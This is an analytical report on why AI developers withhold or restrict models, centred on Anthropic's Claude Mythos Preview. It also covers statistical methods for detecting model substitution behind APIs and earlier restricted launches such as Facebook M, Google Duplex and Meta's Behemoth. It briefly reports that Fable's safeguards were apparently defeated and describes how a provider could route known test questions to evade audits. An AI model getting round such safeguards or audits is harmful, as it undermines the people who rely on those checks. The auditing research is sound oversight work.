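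AISLE also didn't ask its models to build a working attack, only to describe how they would deal with a difficulty that Mythos Preview had overcome in its FreeBSD attack. None suggested Mythos Preview's solution, and AISLE didn't test their suggestions. Fort thinks this inventive engineering sets a model like Mythos Preview apart.

AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that the model is dangerous, but AISLE's weaken the company's claim that withholding it keeps attackers from finding old flaws, since attackers could already search for many of those flaws with cheap models. Withholding the model may still keep them from turning the flaws into attacks.

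Skill at one task is also a poor guide to skill at another. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 by the share of one type of website flaw it found. Semgrep warns that it scored Mythos by a different method from the rest, and that the product it tested was set up to look for many types of flaw. Even so, a company's claim that its model is the best at "cybersecurity" is too broad for any single test to confirm.

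### Comparing a service with its model

A company can restrict access invisibly by keeping a model on sale under the same name but answering with a cheaper or weaker one. To detect this, a tester has to collect many answers and compare their overall pattern with that of a trusted copy of the original model. One odd answer isn't proof, because language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question vary.

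Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used way to do this. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the trusted copy, and then counts how often two answers to a prompt have the same token in the same position. The test statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of that count:

$$\text{MMD}=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

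Here k̄ is the average number of matching positions in a pair of answers. In the first term, both answers come from the trusted copy; in the second, both come from the service; and in the third, one comes from each. If the service runs the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the total should be about zero.

Suppose the prompt is a yes-or-no question, and the trusted copy answers yes 80% of the time but the service only 50%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, and so does a pair with one answer from each. The statistic is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain this gap, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If the random piles rarely give a statistic that large, the service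 is probably running something different from the trusted copy.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, Gao and colleagues detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included quantization, which saves money by storing a model's parameters less precisely. The researchers then tested 31 services, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024, that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its services passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclosed the connection and say they didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

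A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. The company may have quantized the model to save money, changed a setting or made a mistake. The test also requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders can get for Llama but not for Claude or GPT. With a closed model, they can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, so they can't detect a weakness present since launch.

### Limits that affect few requests

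A company can hide a substitution by making it only some of the time. Let ρ be the share of requests that go to a substitute model R, while the rest go to the advertised model P. The service's answers are then a mixture, and the statistic shrinks with the square of ρ:

$$Q=(1-\rho)P+\rho R\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{MMD}(P,Q)=\rho^2\,\text{MMD}(P,R)$$

| Share of requests affected | Statistic, compared with a complete swap | Chance that 200 random requests include an affected one |
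|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 87% |
| 0.03% | 0.000009% | 6% |

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the problem by experiment. The test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantized version of a large model. The last row of the table is the share of requests that Anthropic expected Fable 5's invisible limits to affect. At that rate, a tester would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request.

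Testers can work more efficiently by sending only requests on the subject that may trigger the limit. A tester who suspects that a model's answers on chip design are limited can ask it a few hundred questions about chip design. But the tester still needs to know how well the model would answer without the limit, and for a closed model, only the company has access to an unlimited version.

Newer methods look for individual answers that don't fit. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores every answer by how much it would surprise the advertised model:

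$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token t, s is the surprise, which is higher the less likely the advertised model was to write that token. H is the expected surprise at that point, and σ² is the variance of the surprise. Honest companies run the same model with different settings, which shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first corrects for this shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the answers.

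TokenRhythm tried the method on 26 services that it considered honest and wrongly flagged any one of them at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests and a substitute model answering 10% of them, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. TokenRhythm also tried adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, under similar conditions, and they detected nothing. But the new method never detected 10% substitution in one of the 16 cases, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. A company would find this kind of substitute the easiest to use. The method also works only for models that the tester can download, because it has to calculate how surprising each answer is.

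A company that wants to cheat could also recognise well-known test questions and, as Cai and colleagues point out, send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. They consider the strongest remedy to be special hardware, chips that can certify which program and parameters produced an answer. In their trial, this reduced output by less than 3% when the machine was busy. However, companies would have to choose to offer such certificates, and a company that was cheating probably wouldn't.

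### Watching a service for changes

Outsiders can monitor a service over time without a trusted copy of its model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months. These services report the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. The probabilities vary from one request to the next, but their average should stay the same unless something has changed.

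The researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. When they asked some of the companies for an explanation, two declined to share details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new computers, so the changes remain unexplained.

Most services don't report these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, test those services by finding prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. After a tiny change to the model, it starts giving the same word every time. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice that the company had redirected requests to a different model.

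Outsiders can compare dates like these with the dates of new laws, but a change can also be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A customer who noticed the worse answers might easily have suspected the company of saving money.

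People in countries where a model isn't sold may not be testing that model at all. Many use resellers that claim to pass their requests on to it. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three such resellers. Eleven failed an identity check that compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who tried it only through a reseller could conclude that the model Google had held back was weak.

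In trials where Zhang and colleagues knew the right answer, the identity check wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of dishonest ones. The check is accurate enough to show that the problem is common, but not to prove that any one reseller cheated.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking lessons

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. Unlike Anthropic, Moonshot planned to let everyone download its model, so it limited the model's hacking ability instead of access to the model. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

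Nobody outside Moonshot could check these figures at launch. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the parameters weren't yet public and the announcement was only a launch post. Moonshot promised to publish them by 4 November. Once the parameters are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the same test and see whether the model scores about 81%.

The 90.5% is harder to verify because Moonshot didn't release the version that scored it. An outsider who gets 81% has confirmed the public model's score, but not that Moonshot weakened the model. A company could in principle make up a stronger version to look both more capable and more responsible. Nothing suggests that Moonshot did so, and it could settle the question by letting an institute such as AISI test the unreleased version.

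Outsiders can also use a model's published parameters to test how long such a restriction would last. They can train the model further on hacking material and measure how quickly the skill comes back. If a few hours of training restored it, the restriction would protect the public much less than the lower score suggests.

### From a real danger to a reason

AISI's results show that the danger Anthropic described was real, at least for poorly defended networks, but not that Anthropic withheld the model because of it. A very capable model is often expensive to run, so a company short of chips might have held back the same model, and AISI's results would have been the same.

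An outside test can weaken a false safety claim much more than it can confirm a true one. Suppose an analyst thinks a safety shortfall and a capacity shortage are equally likely reasons for a restriction. If safety were the real reason, a test would find the model dangerous, say, 95% of the time. If the company were short of chips and using safety as an excuse, the test might still find the model dangerous 60% of the time. A finding of danger then has a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability of the safety explanation from 50% to only 61%. A finding of no danger has a ratio of 5/40, which lowers it from 50% to 11%.

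The date of a test matters too. Anthropic made its decision in April, so the stronger results from the newer version in May can't have influenced it. They could help explain why Anthropic kept the restriction afterwards.

The same applies to claims of weakness. Suppose a company says its telephone assistant isn't good enough for Denmark, and a tester finds that 12% of calls in Danish fail. The weakness is real, but if the company sells the assistant in Finland, where 15% of calls fail, it evidently tolerates that much failure, and something else is probably keeping the product out of Denmark. To find out what, the tester would need evidence about the decision itself, such as an internal document or an account from someone who took part.

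## Leaks, insiders and rivals: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

Evidence about a company's motives can come from its internal documents, people involved in a decision, or rivals with a reason to challenge the official account. For Claude Mythos Preview, outsiders have a leaked draft of the announcement, Anthropic's published reasons, memos from OpenAI and remarks by government officials. Since June 2026, they have also been able to compare these accounts with what Anthropic did when it released a public version.

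### The draft that leaked in March

Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable. One was a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos. Anthropic called the files early drafts, so the post was genuine, and blamed the exposure on human error in setting up its publishing software.

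In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cybersecurity and warned that similar models would soon exploit software flaws faster than defenders could repair them. It planned to give access first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own code. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes copies of the draft that appeared online after the leak, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The copies match Nolan's account, which also mentions the expense.

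The passage is valuable because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of hiding a shortage of computing power, so it had no obvious reason to invent high running costs. But Anthropic meant to publish the draft, so the claims about the model's power deserve the same caution as those in any other launch post.

High running costs also differ somewhat from a capacity shortage. A company with plenty of chips could still find few customers willing to pay for such an expensive model. The two are related, though, because the same chips can produce fewer answers when each answer needs more computing.

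The draft therefore supports two explanations. Security determined who would get the model first, and efficiency was a condition for offering it to everyone else.

Another leaked file supports a commercial explanation, though less directly. It described a two-day retreat at an English manor where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan doesn't report which model they would see, but Anthropic evidently used early access to impress corporate customers.

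### Anthropic's explanation in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access to the members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The partners' contracts allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Meanwhile, Anthropic would develop safeguards for later models that it could release to everyone. Anthropic didn't mention running costs when it explained the decision.

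Anthropic knew its own reasons better than any outsider, but it also benefited from the story that its model was too powerful to sell. The word "largely" allows for other causes. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that by May the company was saying safety was the only motive, a stronger claim than the one in the system card.

The missing passage about costs doesn't show that the safety reason was false. Anthropic may have dropped it to avoid helping rivals, to keep the post short, or because the costs had become less important. But someone who read only the April documents would not have known that Anthropic had recently made efficiency a condition for general release.

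### OpenAI's memo and its source

OpenAI offered a different explanation in a note to investors that same week, suggesting that a shortage of computing power might have influenced the decision to limit Mythos. As Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, OpenAI put its own computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, estimated Anthropic's at 1.4, and expected the gap to widen. (Companies often measure data centres by the electrical power they can use.)

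OpenAI supported that last point by citing Ben Thompson, an analyst who writes the newsletter Stratechery, rather than evidence of its own. A summary of *Anthropic's New Model, The Mythos Wolf, Glasswing and Alignment* (2026) lists four motives that Thompson discussed: real security concerns, limited computing power, protection against distillation by Chinese companies, and a focus on selling to businesses. OpenAI mentioned only the limited computing power, which supported its case to investors.

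OpenAI had a lot to gain from repeating an analyst's suggestion. Quartz (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that Anthropic's share of US companies' AI spending had risen to 40% while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. OpenAI also needed to justify an expensive building programme. A company that misleads investors risks a lawsuit, but OpenAI risked little by repeating the suggestion.

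Even if OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's total capacity is right, it doesn't show how much was free to run Mythos. A smaller company with fewer users may have more to spare. Anthropic had recently struggled to keep its services online, according to Ghaffary. Those problems are better evidence of a shortage because customers experienced them directly.

In a memo to staff, OpenAI's chief revenue officer made a similar argument, calling Anthropic's failure to buy enough computing power a "strategic misstep" and accusing the company of building its strategy on fear and restriction. The newsletter Universe of AI describes the memo, based on CNBC's reporting. Executives can be franker with staff than with the public, but they also want to encourage their staff. Both memos describe OpenAI's expansion as "materially ahead and widening", so they probably draw on the same talking points.

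Repetition can make such a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an analyst decides that Thompson's article multiplies the odds that a capacity shortage, rather than safety, explains the restriction by 1.5. If the analyst then reads OpenAI's memo, which repeats Thompson, and three news stories that repeat the memo, the multiplier should stay at about 1.5. Treating all five sources as independent and equally strong evidence would raise it to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

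When reporters asked Anthropic to respond, it pointed to an earlier statement by its finance chief about a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity. It apparently didn't deny the claim about Mythos at that point. A company might avoid the question because it was short of capacity or because it preferred to talk about its growth.

### Objections from the White House

In late April Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House opposed the plan, citing both security and computing power. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the story to the Wall Street Journal and to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg.

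An administration official, even an anonymous one, is a good source for what the administration wanted but may know much less about Anthropic's servers. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. They may have based this belief on private figures or on public reporting.

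The officials had interests too. Agencies including the National Security Agency were already using Mythos and would have had to share its capacity with the new customers. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of its models, although relations were improving.

On 1 May, an Anthropic spokesperson responded to a report about adding some 70 organisations by saying, "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic could have had enough capacity for those organisations but far too little for millions of programmers, so the denial doesn't rule out capacity as a reason for withholding the model from the public.

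Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon described a serious shortage of capacity for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Evans (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year, but it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by 80. Amodei's admission deserves more weight than OpenAI's accusation because he knew the facts. But it also advertised the company's popularity, and it concerned a different product from Mythos Preview.

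Anthropic itself chose the number of partners on 7 April. If the White House's objection to adding more kept that number near 50 in May, it was no longer good evidence of how many customers Anthropic wanted or could serve.

### What each explanation predicts

Critics had meanwhile offered a commercial explanation. David Crawshaw, chief executive of the software company exe.dev, called the security explanation "marketing cover". Crawshaw argued that companies were reserving their best models for large businesses under contract, partly to stop smaller developers from distilling them.

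The explanations can be separated only where they lead to different expectations.

| | Safety shortfall | Capacity shortage | Commercial choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access first | Organisations that maintain or defend important software, even if they can't pay much | Any small group, preferably light users | The most valuable customers, and nobody likely to copy the model |
| Price | No clear prediction, though defenders might get a discount | High at first, then lower as the model becomes cheaper to run | High for as long as few rivals can match the model |
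| New computing deals | They make little difference to the release date | Wider release follows new capacity | They make little difference to the release date |
| Condition for wider release | Safeguards that block dangerous requests | More chips or a more efficient model | Similar models from rivals, or protection against distillation |

### Who got access, and at what price

The list of partners fits all three explanations. Apple and Microsoft maintain software that billions of people use, so they belong in a programme to repair flaws. They are also the customers a company would choose if it wanted large contracts or could serve only a few users. JPMorganChase, as a bank, is an obvious target for hackers, but Anthropic was also courting the financial industry, and Amodei appeared on stage in May with the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

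Two partners are a little more informative. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports widely used free software, is a more natural choice for a security programme than for a sales campaign. Google develops rival models, so a company worried mainly about copying would hesitate to include it. However, Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power, and a contract could forbid it to distil the model.

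The limit on what partners could do with Mythos is stronger evidence. If Anthropic had wanted as much revenue as possible, it would have let JPMorganChase use the model for all its programming and financial analysis. By allowing only cybersecurity work, Anthropic gave up those sales. But the limit would also reduce demand for computing power, so it doesn't help to tell whether the reason was safety or a shortage of capacity.

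Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. An analyst would expect a high price if the model were expensive to run or if the company were taking advantage of scarcity. The price is also compatible with a safety restriction, because a dangerous model can be expensive to run.

But Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use, an average of roughly $2 million for each of about 50 organisations. That is evidence against the idea that it kept Mythos scarce to charge high prices immediately. It is weaker evidence against a longer-term commercial plan, since software companies often give away early access to win customers. The free use would also be surprising if Anthropic were severely short of capacity, but serving 50 organisations might take only a small part of the capacity it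 has.

Prices can give a rough idea of how much harder it would have been to serve everyone. Suppose that price reflects the computing each request needs, and that a fifth of the requests going to Opus 4.6 had moved to Mythos Preview. Taking the original demand for computing as 1, the new demand would be

$$0.8+(0.2\times 5)=1.8$$

Anthropic would have needed 80% more capacity to serve the same number of requests. It was already struggling to keep its services running, so it could hardly have added that much in April. The shortage made a public launch unattractive but not impossible, since Anthropic could have reduced demand by raising the price further or limiting how much each customer used.

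### What had changed by June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after it withheld Mythos Preview. Axios noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The change followed a plan that Anthropic had announced in the April system card, to develop safeguards for models it could release generally. The speed therefore does not necessarily mean that the danger was never serious.

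The safeguards are the best evidence for the safety explanation. A company whose only problem was a chip shortage would have no reason to build a system that passes some of Fable's requests to a weaker model. This would save little computing power, since at least 95% of Fable sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to an early Anthropic figure reported in Fortune (2026). A company interested only in revenue also wouldn't want to refuse paying customers and annoy them with mistakes, which Anthropic admitted it would sometimes make.

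Distillation was also on the list of requests that Fable would not answer itself. This supports the critics because it shows that Anthropic cared about copying when it designed the public version, but it doesn't show that copying was the main reason for the earlier restriction. A company can also have a safety reason to prevent distillation, since a rival's copy might have no safeguards.

Capacity had probably become less of an obstacle by June. Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and, according to *Behold Mythos!*, $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. At twice the price of Opus 4.6, the earlier calculation gives

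$$0.8+(0.2\times 2)=1.2$$

Moving a fifth of the requests to Fable would need 20% more capacity, compared with 80% more for Mythos Preview. This fits the leaked draft's plan to make the model more efficient before a general release. The evidence is indirect, because Anthropic may have accepted a lower profit on each request. Fable was also an update, not just Mythos Preview with added safeguards.

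The timing of the new computing deals is less helpful. The capacity from Google and Broadcom was due to start arriving in 2027, so it can't explain a release in June. On 7 May Fortune reported that Elon Musk was taking $4 billion to become Anthropic's "data landlord", and Fable came out about a month later. That order fits the capacity explanation, but Anthropic needed computing power for Claude Code anyway, so it would have wanted the deal whatever its reason for withholding Mythos. And because the company was making several such deals, one was likely to fall shortly before any major launch.

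Capacity was still short when Fable came out, so Anthropic planned to sell subscribers credits for it. Anthropic could therefore release the model despite a shortage and ration it by price. This makes capacity alone a weaker explanation for the April decision, although the model was probably cheaper to run by June, judging by its price.

### Rivals caught up, and most flaws remained

Other developers may also have influenced the date. *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on 5 May Amodei guessed that rival American labs were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models perhaps six to twelve. Fable arrived five weeks later, within the range he had given for American rivals. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, which had done nearly as well as Mythos in one of the British government's simulated attacks.

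The date of the release fits a safety motive and a commercial one about equally well, because a similar model from a rival both weakens the safety case for a restriction and increases the sales lost to it.

Amodei also said that Anthropic and its partners had found tens of thousands of flaws and that "only a small fraction" had been fixed. They are unlikely to have fixed nearly all the rest in five weeks. Anthropic therefore released Fable before defenders had finished, relying on safeguards to stop customers from using the model to find and exploit the remaining flaws.

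The safety case for the release therefore depended on how well the safeguards worked. The government issued its export directive three days after the launch. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that someone had apparently defeated the safeguards, and that the model's hacking ability justified Anthropic's caution in the spring. Thompson had used Fable by then and found that it made competing models feel small.

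This concession is interesting because OpenAI had cited Thompson's article. But Thompson also thought Fable came from a new, larger generation of models, which would normally cost more to run. His experience with the model therefore supports the security concern without weakening the case that capacity mattered too.

### How much each cause counted

Safety best explains who received Mythos Preview, what they could do with it and what Anthropic changed before the public release, and no other explanation accounts for all three. It also explains why two versions were still on sale in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed Fable because people could misuse a fully available model for cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

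A shortage of computing capacity probably helped prevent a general release in April. The leaked draft is the main evidence, and the high price, the unreliable services and Amodei's account of the shortage support it. OpenAI's memo adds very little. Anthropic might still have sold a harmless model to only a limited number of customers until it became cheaper to run, but it would probably have held Mythos Preview back until it had safeguards even with unlimited chips.

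The evidence for a commercial motive is more mixed. Anthropic gained publicity and closer relations with some of the world's largest companies, and it wanted to prevent distillation, but a company can benefit from a decision it made for another reason. Crawshaw's version of the explanation became less plausible in June, when Anthropic let ordinary customers use a model of the same class at less than half the price. A weaker version, in which the benefits made a safety decision easier to accept, is hard to test but quite likely to be true.

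These explanations also apply to different parts of the story, so any single one would leave out most of it. Safety may have determined the first list of partners, while the White House kept that list short in May and running costs affected the price in June.

### What an insider can and cannot know

People inside a company can correct its official account, but few of them see the whole decision. An engineer who manages servers will hear about the chip shortage, a security researcher about the flaws the model found, and a salesperson about the customers who want it. Each could honestly tell a reporter that their own concern was the reason for the restriction.

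A reporter should therefore ask how the person knows. Someone who attended the meeting where executives made the decision is a better source than someone who heard about it, although people at the same meeting may disagree about which argument was decisive. Readers seldom learn how an unnamed source knows, or whether the source owns shares, has quarrelled with a manager or is speaking with the company's permission. Two unnamed employees are not independent sources if one heard the story from the other.

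Insiders are usually more reliable about whether an unreleased model exists, and what staff use it for, than about why the company hasn't released it. Many employees may have used the model, while only a few executives know the reason for withholding it. A company's denial also needs careful reading, because "We have no finished model waiting for release" could be true even if staff use an unfinished one every day.

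Plans with dates on them would be better evidence than anyone's memory. If Anthropic had reserved enough servers in February for a public launch in April, then cancelled the reservation after seeing the results of its hacking tests, that would be strong evidence that safety concerns changed the outcome. If Anthropic had never planned to have enough servers, a general release in April was unlikely whatever the tests found.

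## Earlier restricted launches, judged in hindsight

Outsiders seldom see a company's plans while a restriction is in force, but they sometimes learn more afterwards. Reporters and company executives have since revealed more about three limited launches from 2015 to 2025: Facebook's assistant M, Google's telephone assistant Duplex and Meta's language model Behemoth. All three seem to have done less at the time than their publicity suggested. OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator that the company held back in 2019 because people might misuse it, is a useful comparison. The weaknesses of these old systems are no guide to what AI can do now, but the companies' decisions are more like current ones.

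### Facebook M

Facebook began testing M inside its Messenger app in August 2015, with a few hundred people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Users typed requests, such as buying a gift or booking a restaurant, and M carried them out. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, wrote that the AI behind M was "trained and supervised by people" (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Meet M, Facebook’s personal assistant that lives inside Messenger*). That was true, but it didn't make clear whether staff checked a few replies or wrote most of them.

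Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported that Facebook employed "a few dozen" of these people, called trainers. Messenger had about 700 million users, so even if each trainer could have served 10,000 of them, M would have needed 70,000 trainers. Smith (2015) concluded that M could reach even a fraction of Messenger's users only if the AI became good enough to relieve its human staff, which "may take a while".

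Marcus was more hopeful. In a BuzzFeed interview from November 2015, which cur.at reproduces, he said M could grow and "fiercely" rejected the suggestion that it was a person pretending to be a machine. He said the software drafted a reply to every request, and a trainer either sent the draft or wrote a better one for the software to learn from. Six weeks earlier, he said, it couldn't draft a good reply to a request for flowers, and now it could handle most of the order. The reporter pointed out that nobody could verify this without watching the software and the trainers at work. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the method was sensible but predicted that M still wouldn't match a human concierge a year later, because people's requests were too varied.

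Etzioni was right. In April 2017 M's leader, Laurent Landowski, told MIT Technology Review that his team sometimes guessed it would take three or five years to automate the work, "but maybe it's 10 years or more". Big Medium's *Facebook’s perfect, impossible chatbot*, which summarises the article, adds that Facebook wouldn't say how many people it employed on M. The same month, Facebook gave all US Messenger users a feature, also called M, that did six simple things, such as suggesting stickers and hailing a ride. Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) called it a "dramatically scaled down version".

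Facebook closed the original M in January 2018. It had reached only about 2,000 people, all in California, according to Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M*. In a statement quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, the company said it had launched the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" and had learned a lot. The statement doesn't mention difficulty with automation. But M was more than a research exercise, since Marcus had said in 2015 that Facebook wouldn't be working on it unless it had a good chance of reaching a wide audience.

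M most likely had few users because its capabilities fell short, and Facebook couldn't afford to provide everyone with the labour that made up for this. Landowski gave the best evidence for this explanation 20 months after the launch. The capability shortfall explains the closure less completely. By 2018 Facebook was in trouble over fake news and foreign interference in elections, and it was hiring 4,000 more content moderators. It might have gone on paying M's trainers if it had had fewer problems.

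Some of M's limits were also unrelated to its ability. For example, it refused to direct a user to an abortion clinic. When asked about M's limits, Marcus said that a company of Facebook's size couldn't get away with the mistakes that people forgive in a start-up.

### Google Duplex

Google demonstrated Duplex in May 2018 with recordings of it phoning a hair salon and a restaurant in a lifelike voice. The demonstration didn't mention human help, but a technical post, Leviathan and Matias's *Google Duplex* (2018), said that the system completed "the majority of its tasks" alone and passed the rest to a human operator. It could converse only on narrow subjects for which Google had trained it. Later in 2018 Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Google's assistant, said that 80% of calls needed no operator, according to PhoneArena's *Google Duplex stars in new official video*. The article added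 that Google apparently wanted a higher share before the launch.

In November 2018 Google opened Duplex to a small group of people with its Pixel phones in New York, Atlanta, Phoenix and San Francisco. Firstpost (2018) reported that Google said it was starting slowly to give users a "good experience". In March 2019 Google extended the service to 43 states, though VentureBeat's *Google Duplex rolls out to Pixel phones in 43 states* noted that Duplex still couldn't book haircuts. The Verge's *Google Duplex automated restaurant reservations expand to 43 US states* attributed the seven missing states, which included Texas, to local laws. The lack of haircut bookings must have had another cause, because it applied everywhere.

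Two months later, reporters tried the service. The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) describes a waiter who took a booking from a man with an Irish accent. The caller denied being a robot, and Google later confirmed that he worked in a call centre. Google also told the paper that people started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped into about 15% of the calls that the software had started. The share that the software handled from beginning to end was therefore

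$$0.75\times 0.85\approx 0.64$$

People did at least part of the work in the other 36%.

The reporters' own results were worse, because people made three of their four successful bookings. If people start a quarter of all calls, the chance that they would make at least three of four bookings is only about 5%. But two of the bookings were at the same restaurant, so the sample is effectively even smaller than four.

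Google replied that it used people partly out of respect for businesses. Android Authority's *Google Duplex callers are sometimes actually humans* (2019) reports that the system checked each request before calling and passed it to a person if, for instance, the customer's name looked like a prank, the phone number was foreign or the restaurant was in a hotel. Fox said Google wasn't aggressively trying to remove people from the process, because that could make calls worse for restaurant staff. The New York Times suggested that Google might also be using human calls to train the software.

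The 25% figure therefore reflects Google's caution as well as any weakness in Duplex. The 15% figure is a better measure of ability because it covers calls that the software started but needed help with. That rate is only slightly better than the 20% implied by Fox's earlier figure, and the software may have been getting easier calls by then.

Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, published during the pandemic, reported that 99% of calls were entirely automated. By then Duplex was also phoning shops to check their opening hours, which is presumably easier than booking a table. Even if only a quarter of its calls were bookings, and people helped with nothing else, they would have helped with only 4% of bookings. If Google's figure is right, the capability shortfall of 2019 was real but temporary.

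In its first months, Duplex was much like M, with a small group of users and a reliance on human help. M later closed, while Duplex improved. Human help is therefore good evidence that a system is weak today, but it is a poor predictor of whether the system will stay weak.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta (formerly Facebook) released two smaller models in its Llama 4 family and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it used to teach other models. Meta called Behemoth "one of the smartest LLMs" (large language models), according to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025).

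About six weeks later The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was holding Behemoth back. Meta had planned to launch it at a conference in April, then postponed it to June, and then to the autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* says that engineers were struggling to improve the model and that people inside the company questioned whether it was enough of an advance to justify a public release. Meta also worried that Behemoth wouldn't live up to the company's earlier claims, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025).

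These articles all relay the Journal's unnamed sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. An earlier report from The Information gives some separate support, though it may share some sources with the Journal. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) relays The Information's account that Meta had repeatedly delayed Llama 4 as a whole because of disappointing test results.

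Nusca (2025) pointed out in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that Meta had never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, why a company with so many chips and researchers had no leading model. Bosworth answered that the first three generations of Llama had been at the forefront, then spoke of a "real gap" that had "been pretty public". His answer supports the view that Meta had fallen behind, but it is weaker evidence about why Meta held back Behemoth.

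If the reports are right, Behemoth's capabilities fell short of expectations. It may have been Meta's best model but still too small an improvement to launch after so much praise. Protecting the company's reputation is a commercial motive, so the technical and business causes are hard to separate here. A chip shortage is a less plausible explanation, because Meta normally lets people download Llama models and run them on their own computers.

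Behemoth's delay came from problems at Meta and did not mean that the whole field had reached a limit. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5 was also late, and that some researchers took such delays as a sign that AI would advance far more slowly. But by September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-2's staged release

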